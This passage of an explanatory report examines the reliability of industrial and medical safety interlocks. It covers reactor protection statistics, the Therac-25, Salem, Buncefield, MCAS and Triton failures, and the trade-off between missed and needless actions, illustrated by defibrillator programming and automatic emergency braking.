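A hundred demands without a failure therefore show only that the PFD is probably below 0.03. Showing that it is below 0.001, the threshold for SIL 3, takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000. If the interlock fails once, the 0.001 threshold takes about 4,700 demands instead. The vessel in the example has one demand every 10 years, so it would take 30,000 years to accumulate 3,000 demands.

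Operators can shorten this by pooling the records of many similar plants, which assumes the plants are alike. They can also count tests as demands, which assumes each test exercises the equipment as a real emergency would.

### What the records of American reactors showed

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor by dropping control rods into its core. In the Westinghouse design, the power that holds the rods up passes through two circuit breakers, and opening either one releases the rods. According to Eide and colleagues, nuclear engineers in the late 1960s thought this duplication kept the frequency of failures to shut down below one in a million per year, so they left such failures out of the plants' design requirements. An advisory committee questioned this in 1969 because common-cause failures might make the systems less reliable than the designers believed. By 1973,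 an official study had estimated the probability of failure on demand (PFD) at about 0.00007.

Eide and colleagues tried to settle the figure from experience. Westinghouse reactors in the United States had 1,845 unplanned shutdowns between 1984 and 1995, and the protection system worked every time. The 3/n rule puts the PFD below about 0.0016. The researchers used a Bayesian method that in effect adds half a failure to a record with none, which gave an average estimate of 0.00027 and an upper limit of 0.001. Including 3,262 routine tests lowered the average to 0.0001. Twelve years of real demands across the whole fleet were barely enough on their own to establish SIL 3.

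The researchers considered even the lower figure too pessimistic, so they turned to the components, which fail often enough to estimate their failure rates. They and their colleagues went through about 15,000 failure records. For example, the cards that send the order to open the breakers had failed twice in 7,424 demands, and the devices that compare each reading with its limit had failed about 40 times in 56,235. They used a fault tree, a diagram of all the combinations of component failures that would defeat the system, to calculate an overall PFD of 0.000022 from these rates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published similar studies of two other manufacturers' reactors, summarised in its *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*.

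| Manufacturer | Period | Records examined | Estimated failures | Share due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Westinghouse** | 1984–1995 | 15,000 | 1 in 45,000 demands | 95% |
| **General Electric** | 1984–1995 | 7,000 | 1 in 170,000 | Over 99% |
| **Combustion Engineering** | 1984–1998 | 2,400 | 1 in 130,000 to 150,000 | 99% |

These estimates leave out any help from the operators. On the Westinghouse reactors, the manual shutdown button bypasses the cards most likely to fail. Eide and colleagues calculated that operators pressing it would prevent about three-quarters of the remaining failures. They assumed that the operator would fail to act 1% of the time if the alarms were working, and half the time if most of the alarms had failed too.

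The estimates are only as reliable as their treatment of common-cause failures, which rests on little evidence. Almost half of the Westinghouse figure comes from one event, the simultaneous failure of both cards that order the breakers to open. The study estimated that this happens once in 100,000 demands, compared with about once in 9 million if the cards failed independently. The main calculation included no actual case of it. The researchers left out the one known case, in 1989, because it resulted from maintenance on a reactor that was shut down and the staff found it before restarting. They instead derived the rate from common-cause failures in other components.

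The choice of period also matters, because the clean record begins in 1984, the year after breakers failed to open at the Salem plant in New Jersey. Eide and colleagues acknowledge that those could count as failures of the whole system, but they excluded them because the industry had since modified the breakers. This is reasonable for predicting how the modified equipment will perform.

Testing found most of the faults before they mattered. NRC reports that on the Combustion Engineering reactors, real demands revealed only two component failures, and staff found the rest mainly through tests and routine plant tours. On General Electric reactors, valves that release the rods had seats made of the wrong material, and in 1984 this fault affected every such valve at one plant. NRC credits testing a tenth of the rods every four months with catching such problems while they were still developing.

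### Why software needs a different approach

The formulas above describe parts that work when new and fail at random later. Software does not wear out; a programming mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so there is no failure rate per hour to put into λT / 2. A second channel running the same program does not protect against such mistakes, because both copies fail on the same input, which makes β 100%.

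A fault of this type made the timer on British trains restart when a train approached the buffers very slowly. Every unit had the fault, so technicians who replaced one would have fitted another with the same problem.

IEC 61508 accordingly keeps software out of the probability calculations. The guidance in IEC (2010) gives methods for calculating the probability of hardware failures, including common-cause ones, but for software it gives worked examples of choosing development techniques from tables. The software part of the standard sets requirements for each stage of development and for later modifications. The techniques in the draft of its next edition, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, are "graded against the required systematic capability", a rating of how well the design process guards against built-in mistakes. A SIL 3 label on a program therefore describes its development process and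 does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown the program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

Simulation can supply some direct evidence, since a computer can run 3,000 demands in far less time than a plant would take to produce them. The 3/n rule applies to the results if the simulated cases occur in the same proportions as real ones, which is hard to achieve. For example, testers who never thought of very slow trains could have run the British timer thousands of times without a failure. Any change to the program also creates a new system, so strictly the count should start again.

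*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) concludes that operating experience does not yet let researchers routinely estimate the reliability of digital components as they do for hardware. Among 1,580 reports of safety-significant events at American reactors from 2016 to 2023, the study found 43 that involved digital equipment, 20 of them related to software. In a broader industry database going back to 1997, 61% of the software-related failures had no known cause. The databases also lack consistent counts of devices, operating hours and demands.

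A third edition of IEC 61508 will clarify how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, which it sorts into "technology classes". Voting on it closed on November 13, 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft from BSI applies the software requirements unchanged to class I, and for class II it adds requirements from a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

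## How safety interlocks and automatic overrides have failed

An interlock with a low calculated failure rate gives little protection if the fault that creates a danger can also disable the interlock. Engineers therefore try to give an interlock its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the process. This independence costs money and is easy to lose. A designer may decide that software makes a separate device unnecessary, or a technician may leave a switch in the wrong position, and the process will still run as before.

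### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a hospital machine that treated tumours with either an electron beam or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, explain that a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, because a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. If the machine produced that current with the turntable in another position, the filter would not be there to weaken the beam.

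An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits to prevent this. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which made the Therac-25, decided not to duplicate all of them and relied instead on the software that also positioned the turntable and set the beam.

Hospitals installed only 11 of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three patients died of complications, including one who already had terminal cancer. A fourth lost a breast and the use of an arm.

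The fault behind two of the deaths depended on how fast the operator typed. In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and for most of that time it did not register a change of mode. She finished the correction within those eight seconds, so one part of the program left the beam set for X-rays while another moved the turntable to the electron position.

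The patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the screen showed too little radiation. It also showed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. The machine often paused for harmless reasons, so the operator pressed the key to continue. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault, which he had to practise typing fast enough to trigger.

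A different mistake caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was not at zero. The counter went up by one each time the set-up routine ran, which it did several hundred times per treatment. It could not go above 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press the "set" button at one of those moments. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

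AECL could correct each mistake with a small change to the code, but Leveson and Turner argue that removing known bugs one at a time does not make such a machine safe. The best evidence is the older Therac-20, whose software also contained the Tyler fault. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses, up to three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to the unusual ways the students edited the settings. The same fault had killed patients on the Therac-25, but on the Therac-20 separate circuits kept the beam off, and the only result was blown fuses.

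AECL had several chances to restore that protection. After an overdose at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a small switch on the turntable and redesigned it. AECL then told hospitals that the hazard analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. A consultant and Canada's radiation regulator both asked for a separate device to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not add one. When staff at Yakima reported a suspicious burn in early 1986, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it, a belief based partly on the claimed improvement.

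In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian counterpart had the manufacturer, AECL, advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. The repaired machines had a position sensor on the turntable and a circuit, independent of the software, that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. After an error in the dose system, the operator now had to re-enter the whole treatment. Ed Miller of the FDA wrote that he could not be certain all the software faults had been found, but he was confident that the new safeguards would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

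### Salem: two breakers with the same neglected latch

Salem's reactor, like other Westinghouse reactors, had two breakers, and opening either one would shut the reactor down. On February 25, 1983, during start-up, neither opened when the protection system signaled them to. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*.

The manual button worked because each breaker contained two devices that could open it. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage device, which releases a latch when it loses power. The button also operated a second device, the shunt trip. *Salem Restart* (Dircks, 1983) reports initial findings by Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff that the latches had stuck in the undervoltage devices in both breakers, probably through some combination of dirt, wear and poor lubrication. The plant had done no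 preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. Work orders for a repair in January described the job as unrelated to safety, so quality-assurance staff did not review it.

The plant's weekly breaker test used the shunt trip, not the undervoltage device that stuck. Technicians tested each undervoltage device only every two months. The NRC staff listed too-frequent operation as a possible cause of the wear and told the plant to do the weekly test less often, so the test may have contributed to the wear as well as missed the fault.

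There had been several warnings. One breaker at Salem had failed a test in August 1982, and another stuck during a real shutdown in January 1983. The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) lists similar failures of single breakers at four other plants. Whenever one breaker stuck during a shutdown, the second opened and the reactor stopped as usual, which made the fault look less urgent than it was.

Salem's two breakers had already failed together on February 22. An operator pressed the manual button at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so the shutdown looked normal and the plant restarted the reactor. Staff discovered the failure on February 26, when questions from the NRC led them to re-examine the computer's record of events. The failures injured nobody. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* notes that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then,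 and that the same failure at full power could have led to a very serious accident.

In July 1983 the NRC required all plants to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting and to test protective equipment after maintenance, according to its *Issue 75*. Westinghouse plants also had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip, so that it could open each breaker in two ways, and all plants had to test such alternatives separately. A 1984 rule addressed cases where the reactor still does not shut down. It requires reactors of Salem's general type to have equipment "diverse from the reactor trip system" that automatically starts a backup supply of cooling water to the steam generators, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile.

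The task force that studied Salem blamed poor maintenance and poor management, yet one of its main proposals was a second, different shutdown system. According to an NRC meeting record, W. Kerr asked how that proposal matched the problem. Different equipment helps if one type of latch sticks and the other does not, but it helps much less if the plant neglects both. The requirements for maintenance and testing were therefore at least as important as the new hardware.

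### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

On the night of December 10, 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. A gauge showed the level in the control room and was supposed to trigger three alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch, set above all three alarm levels, was meant to close the pipeline valves without anyone having to act.

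The regulators' report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), gives the sequence of events. The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. at a reading below all the alarm levels, so no alarm sounded. The switch did not respond either. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was pouring from vents in the roof, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The vapour cloud grew to about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the depot adjoined a large industrial estate that would have been much busier on a weekday.

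The high-level switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and lowering it disabled the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had included the lower position for customers who wanted to detect low levels, so that position served no purpose on this tank. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle between tests. The contractor that installed the switch, Motherwell Control Systems, apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After each test, the technicians left the lever in the disabled position or free to drop into it.

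The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and often nobody logged the fault. The switch was disabled, and the regulators point out that each device's fault made the depot depend more on the other device. Managers never considered the two problems together.

Supervisors had also come to rely on the alarms as the normal way to decide when to stop filling, although the alarms were meant only to back up their own attention. They could not see the flow rate in the pipeline, which rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Their screen had an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge system could also compare the expected movement of fuel with the measured level and raise an alarm if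 they disagreed. Staff had not set this up properly for Tank 912.

The investigation found that auditors had checked whether the Buncefield depot had safety procedures but not whether anyone followed them. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. TAV added a pin to stop the lever from going below the middle position.

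In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's main remedy was automatic overfill protection that is "physically and electrically separate and independent from the tank gauging system". The Board also wanted the depot receiving the fuel to be able to stop the flow itself. Buncefield already had a separate switch meant to stop the flow automatically, so this design would have prevented the accident only if someone had kept it working. The Board therefore asked for regular tests of the whole protective system, from level sensor to valve, and new types of sensor that are easier to inspect.

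### MCAS: an override on an aircraft in flight

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tend to lift the nose. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a vane on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

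On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, left Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading triggered MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, which pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it with the switches on his control column, but a few seconds after he released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a faulty vane reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, which crashed and killed all 157 people on board.

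Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement of the tail to about 0.6 degrees, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speed. Because MCAS could act again after every correction, a single faulty sensor could cause it to keep moving the tail towards the end of its range unless the pilots completely undid each movement.

Indonesia's transport safety committee found in 2019 that Boeing had relied on a single sensor to trigger MCAS and had assumed that pilots would recognise the resulting tail movement and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported the same year that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off with it. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash.

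After that crash, Boeing told pilots to cut the electric power to the tail if this happened. The Ethiopian crew did so, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Therac-25 could have stopped its beam at any moment with little harm to the patient. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe stop, because someone or something must keep controlling it. Pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so a needless action by MCAS was more dangerous than no action. This makes the choice of a single sensor hard to defend. With two sensors, the system could detect a disagreement and switch itself off, even if it could not tell which sensor was wrong.

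When the US Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare readings from both angle-of-attack vanes and stay off if they differed too much. MCAS may now act only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots must always be able to overcome it by pulling on the column. Letting people override automatic systems also has risks. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who misread the situation cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically.

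### Triton: attackers in the shutdown system

In 2017, attackers entered the computer network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down if conditions become dangerous. These are separate from the computers that run the plant day to day. The security company FireEye, which investigated, named the malicious software Triton.

The attackers tried to alter the program in the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency between their duplicated processors and moved to their safe state, which shut the plant down. FireEye concluded that the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage. The attack hurt nobody. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute and said the attack had caused two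 emergency shutdowns.

The controllers had a physical key that could block changes to their program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The manufacturer and US officials advised plants to keep the key in the locked position, isolate safety controllers from other networks and investigate any unexplained change. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, requires a security risk assessment for safety systems like these.

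The usual reliability calculations also do not hold during an attack, because they treat failures as random. An attacker can disable a safeguard and then create the emergency it was meant to stop. Duplicated controllers do not help if the attacker can change them all in the same way. In this case, the self-check helped because it triggered a shutdown when it found an unexpected difference.

### What the failures had in common

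In each case, people had seen signs of trouble beforehand.

| Case | Where independence was missing | Earlier sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Therac-25** | The same software set the beam and checked the setting | Unexplained burns at other hospitals |
| **Salem** | Both breakers had the same type of latch and the same lack of maintenance | Single breakers had stuck at Salem and elsewhere |
| **Buncefield** | All three alarms relied on one gauge, and the separate switch was disabled | The gauge had stuck 14 times |
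| **737 MAX** | MCAS relied on one vane | MCAS had misbehaved on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight |
| **Triton** | Attackers could reach the safety controllers through the plant's network | An earlier shutdown that staff had taken for an equipment fault |

A backup can also depend on the part it is supposed to back up. On September 3, 2025, the cable linking the two cars of Lisbon's Glória funicular came loose, and one car ran downhill and crashed, killing 16 people. Portugal's rail accident investigators reported three days later that the brakes had come on but did not provide a backup for the cable, because they were too weak to hold a moving car without the other car's weight on the cable. Anyone testing such a system should remove the part that might fail and check whether the backup still works.

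Regular testing guards against hidden faults only if the test uses the same path as a real emergency and leaves the equipment ready to act. Salem's weekly test did not use that path, and the extra operation may have worn the latches. At Buncefield, the test left the switch disabled. In the 2009 Fort Totten train collision, a track circuit also failed to detect a stationary train. Someone other than the tester should confirm afterwards that the protection is back in service.

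Maintenance played some part in the failures at Salem, at Buncefield and on the Lion Air aircraft, where a repair shop had set the replacement vane wrongly. The jobs were simple, but the people doing them did not know what depended on the result. Dircks reports that the latest repair at Salem had not followed the breaker manufacturer's current instructions. At Buncefield, TAV had not clearly explained what the padlock was for, and Motherwell had not asked. A label stating that the switch would not work without the padlock might have prevented the accident.

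The amount of harm depended on how much the system could do before anything stopped it. MCAS could act repeatedly with no effective limit. The original Therac-25 shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to give a patient a fatal dose. In both systems, a separately enforced limit on the size of a single action would have reduced the harm from faults that nobody had yet discovered.

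A record without accidents encouraged people to trust all of this equipment more than the evidence justified. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 before the first accident there. By the 3/n rule, 500 patients without an overdose show only that the risk was probably below 0.6% per patient, which is far too high for a medical machine. Even that figure assumes that conditions stayed the same, but the operator had become faster with practice, so the earlier treatments had hardly tested the fault that her speed eventually triggered. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but it explicitly excluded programming errors.

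### What accident reports cannot show

Investigators study cases where something went wrong, so these five cannot show how often interlocks fail. They leave out successes such as the Westinghouse reactors' clean record in the years after Salem. The Therac-20's circuits protected patients for years, but each success looked like a minor breakdown until Borger worked out why the fuses were blowing.

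Failures also go unrecorded. When the Therac-25 accidents happened, American hospitals did not have to report such incidents to the manufacturer or the government. Leveson and Turner cite a congressional audit which found that the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation of the Therac-25. Salem's first double failure would have been recorded as a routine shutdown if the NRC had not asked questions after the second.

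The cases are still good evidence of how independence can fail, since investigators traced most of them to a specific mechanism. An operator cannot use them to judge whether a particular interlock is reliable enough, or whether another safeguard would prevent more accidents than it causes. To judge that, the operator has to record every time a safeguard was needed and every time it acted needlessly, including the times when no harm resulted.

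## Setting the threshold between missed and needless actions

An operator can nearly always reduce missed actions by letting a system act on weaker evidence, but the system will then take more needless actions. Voting among several sensors eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common real danger is.

### A rule for acting on an uncertain reading

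Suppose that a certain reading means real danger with probability p. Let N be the cost of a needless action and M the cost of a missed one. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × N. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × N, which rearranges to:

Act when p > N / (N + M)

If a missed action does 99 times as much harm as a needless one, the threshold for acting is a 1% chance of real danger. Out of 100 readings at exactly that threshold, about one is a real danger. Acting on all of them leads to 99 needless actions, which together do as much harm as missing the one danger. Above 1%, acting does less harm than not acting. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

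M should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If braking would avoid only half the harm of a collision, M falls to 49.5 and the threshold rises to about 2%.

The rule also needs a probability, but most systems measure something else, such as speed or heart rate. Someone has to find out from past cases how often each reading meant danger. The scores that platforms use to remove posts need the same check.

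### When danger is rare

The table shows the result for a million cases when a hypothetical detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and reacts wrongly to only 1% of safe ones. It uses the same costs of 1 and 99.

| Dangerous cases | Correct actions | Needless actions | Precision | Cost of acting on every alarm | Cost of never acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 19,800 | 990,000 |
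| **1 in 1,000** | 990 | 9,990 | 9% | 10,980 | 99,000 |
| **1 in 10,000** | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% | 10,098 | 9,900 |
| **1 in 100,000** | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10,010 | 990 |

When 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, 91% of the actions are needless, but the system prevents most of the harm and is well worth running. When 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, precision falls just below the 1% needed to break even, and the same detector does slightly more harm than good. Neither a large share of needless actions nor good laboratory results are therefore enough to judge whether a threshold is good.

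When danger is this rare, catching the last few dangerous cases hardly changes precision. In the 1-in-10,000 row, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing wrong reactions from 1% to 0.1% of safe cases would raise it to 9%.

### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device that surgeons place in the chest of someone at risk of sudden cardiac death. It monitors the heart and treats a dangerous rhythm within seconds, when the patient may already be unconscious. It can give a shock or use pacing, a burst of much weaker pulses that often restores a normal rhythm.

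The dangerous rhythms start in the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that may be fatal or stop by itself. Rhythms from the upper chambers, such as atrial fibrillation, can also make the heart race but rarely need a shock.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator acts when the heart rate stays above a set value for a set time, as *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains. Doctors can therefore adjust two thresholds. Raising the rate threshold excludes slower rhythms, which are less often dangerous. A longer time threshold lets harmless episodes end on their own, so a rhythm that continues is more likely to be dangerous. If the delay is too long, though, the patient may faint and be hurt in the fall.

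### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors used to favour setting implanted defibrillators to treat patients quickly. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this by randomly assigning 1,500 patients, who had all received a defibrillator as a precaution, to one of three settings. It followed them for 1.4 years on average. The American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012) and *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describe the trial.

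| Setting | When the device treats (beats per minute) | Patients | Had inappropriate treatment | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional** | 170–199 for 2.5 seconds, or 200 and above for 1 second | 514 | 20% | 6.6% |
| **High rate** | 200 and above for 2.5 seconds | 500 | 4% | 3.2% |
| **Long delay** | 170–199 for 60 seconds, 200–249 for 12 seconds, or 250 and above for 2.5 seconds | 486 | 5% | 4.3% |

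The new settings reduced inappropriate treatment by 79% and 76%, adjusted for each patient's follow-up time, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *MADIT-RIT trial shows improved device programming reduces inappropriate therapy*. The high-rate setting reduced the risk of death by 55%. The estimated reduction with the long delay was 44%, but the uncertainty range just included no effect.

Waiting longer before treatment did not cause more fainting. In the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), 4.5% of patients fainted whether the device used the long delay or the conventional setting. With the long delay, 3% received a shock for a real ventricular rhythm, compared with 4% under the conventional setting, but only 2% received pacing for one, compared with 18%. This implies that many of the rhythms treated under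 the conventional setting would have stopped by themselves. Doctors had counted those treatments as appropriate because the device had identified the rhythm correctly, even though the patients had not needed them.

It is less clear why fewer patients died. In an earlier trial, MADIT II, patients who received an inappropriate shock had twice the risk of death, but they may have been sicker to begin with. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites evidence for that explanation, in which repeated shocks triggered by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse outlook but shocks caused by a faulty wire were not. Random assignment rules out such differences between patients as the main explanation for the MADIT-RIT result, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Most of the inappropriate treatment that the new settings prevented was pacing, so damage from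 shocks probably does not explain the whole effect. In 2014, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* still described the cause as incompletely evaluated. The comparison of the high-rate and conventional groups also rests on only 50 deaths, and Boston Scientific, which makes the devices, paid for the trial.

Other studies support the main finding about needless treatment. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports on PREPARE, a study of longer detection times and less aggressive settings. In the first year, 9% of patients received a shock, compared with 17% under older settings, and fainting from abnormal rhythms did not increase. In an editorial that Stuart quotes in *AHA*, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating and accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms.

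### How often defibrillators still shock needlessly

With modern settings, about 7% of patients with an implanted defibrillator receive an inappropriate shock within four years, according to *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy*. Rates vary with the device and the patients. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports rates of about 10% after one year and 15% after five in the PRAETORIAN trial, which compared devices with wires inside the heart to devices with wires under the skin.

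A newer type of implantable defibrillator has its wire under the breastbone, outside the heart and veins. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports that 7.1% of registry patients with this type had an inappropriate shock in the first year. About 40% of the episodes occurred because the device picked up electrical signals from outside the heart. In another 31%, it mistook the signal from the upper chambers for an extra heartbeat. Adjusting the threshold does little about such faults. If a device counts every beat twice, it reads a pulse of 110 as 220, above even the high-rate setting in MADIT-RIT.

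A better setting helps patients only if someone programs it into their devices. One hospital programmed higher heart-rate thresholds and longer delays before treatment into both new and existing defibrillators. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* found that these patients received less inappropriate treatment than the hospital's earlier patients and had similar rates of fainting and death.

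### How well automatic emergency braking works

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses a camera, radar or both to measure the distance to a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing. It divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision. When that time gets short, the system warns the driver with a sound and a light, then applies the brakes if the driver does not.

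A car that brakes at 0.9 g, close to the limit on a dry road, needs about 11 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 44 metres from 100 km/h. To avoid hitting a stationary car, a system travelling at 50 km/h must start braking 0.8 seconds before the collision would happen, and at 100 km/h it must start 1.6 seconds before. The longer interval gives the car ahead more time to turn off, or a pedestrian more time to step back, so a system that prevents collisions at high speed has to act on less certain predictions.

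The largest crash study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. It comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which carmakers run jointly with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The government pays for the partnership and the members decide by consensus, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*, so carmakers help direct research on their own products.

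The researchers had no record of how far each car had travelled, so they compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. For example, if cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars with AEB did so 500 times for every 1,000, the estimated reduction would be 50%. The table gives the actual estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

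| Type of crash | All severities | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hitting the vehicle in front** | 49.1% fewer (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% fewer (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% fewer (36.2–46.9) |
| **Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other non-motorist** | 8.5% fewer (3.6–13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% fewer (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% fewer (1.5–17.8) |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has improved. The reduction in crashes with the vehicle in front rose from 45.5% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for those from 2021 to 2023. A General Motors and University of Michigan study of more than 700,000 crashes of GM vehicles linked AEB with 57% fewer injury crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026).

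The PARTS method assumes that AEB doesn't affect how often a car is hit from behind. If needless braking caused more of those collisions, the method would count the increase as extra driving and overstate AEB's benefit. PARTS cites comparisons with mileage data to support this assumption. The study gives good evidence that AEB prevents crashes with the vehicle in front, but it cannot show how many crashes AEB causes.

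### Braking without cause

Most evidence about needless braking comes from complaints. In 2023, Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* reported that NHTSA was investigating about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road. In 2024, NHTSA expanded another investigation to nearly 3 million Hondas.

Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in 2021 after a software update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. According to its recall report, Tesla turned off the warnings and automatic braking on affected cars while it prepared a correction.

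Complaints cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because many drivers never report a brief jolt of the brakes and nobody counts the occasions when the system correctly did nothing. NHTSA acknowledged in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that it had too little data to estimate how often needless braking happens.

### The dispute over the American rule

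Nearly all new American cars already have automatic emergency braking (AEB) under a voluntary pledge that 20 carmakers made in 2016. The pledge set a low standard. According to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), by the insurer-funded research body IIHS, a system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS adds that many current systems perform much better.

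A federal rule issued in May 2024 requires cars' automatic emergency braking systems to prevent any contact with the vehicle in front in tests at up to 62 mph, and with pedestrians, including in the dark. The systems must operate at up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians. Two further tests check that they do not brake needlessly.

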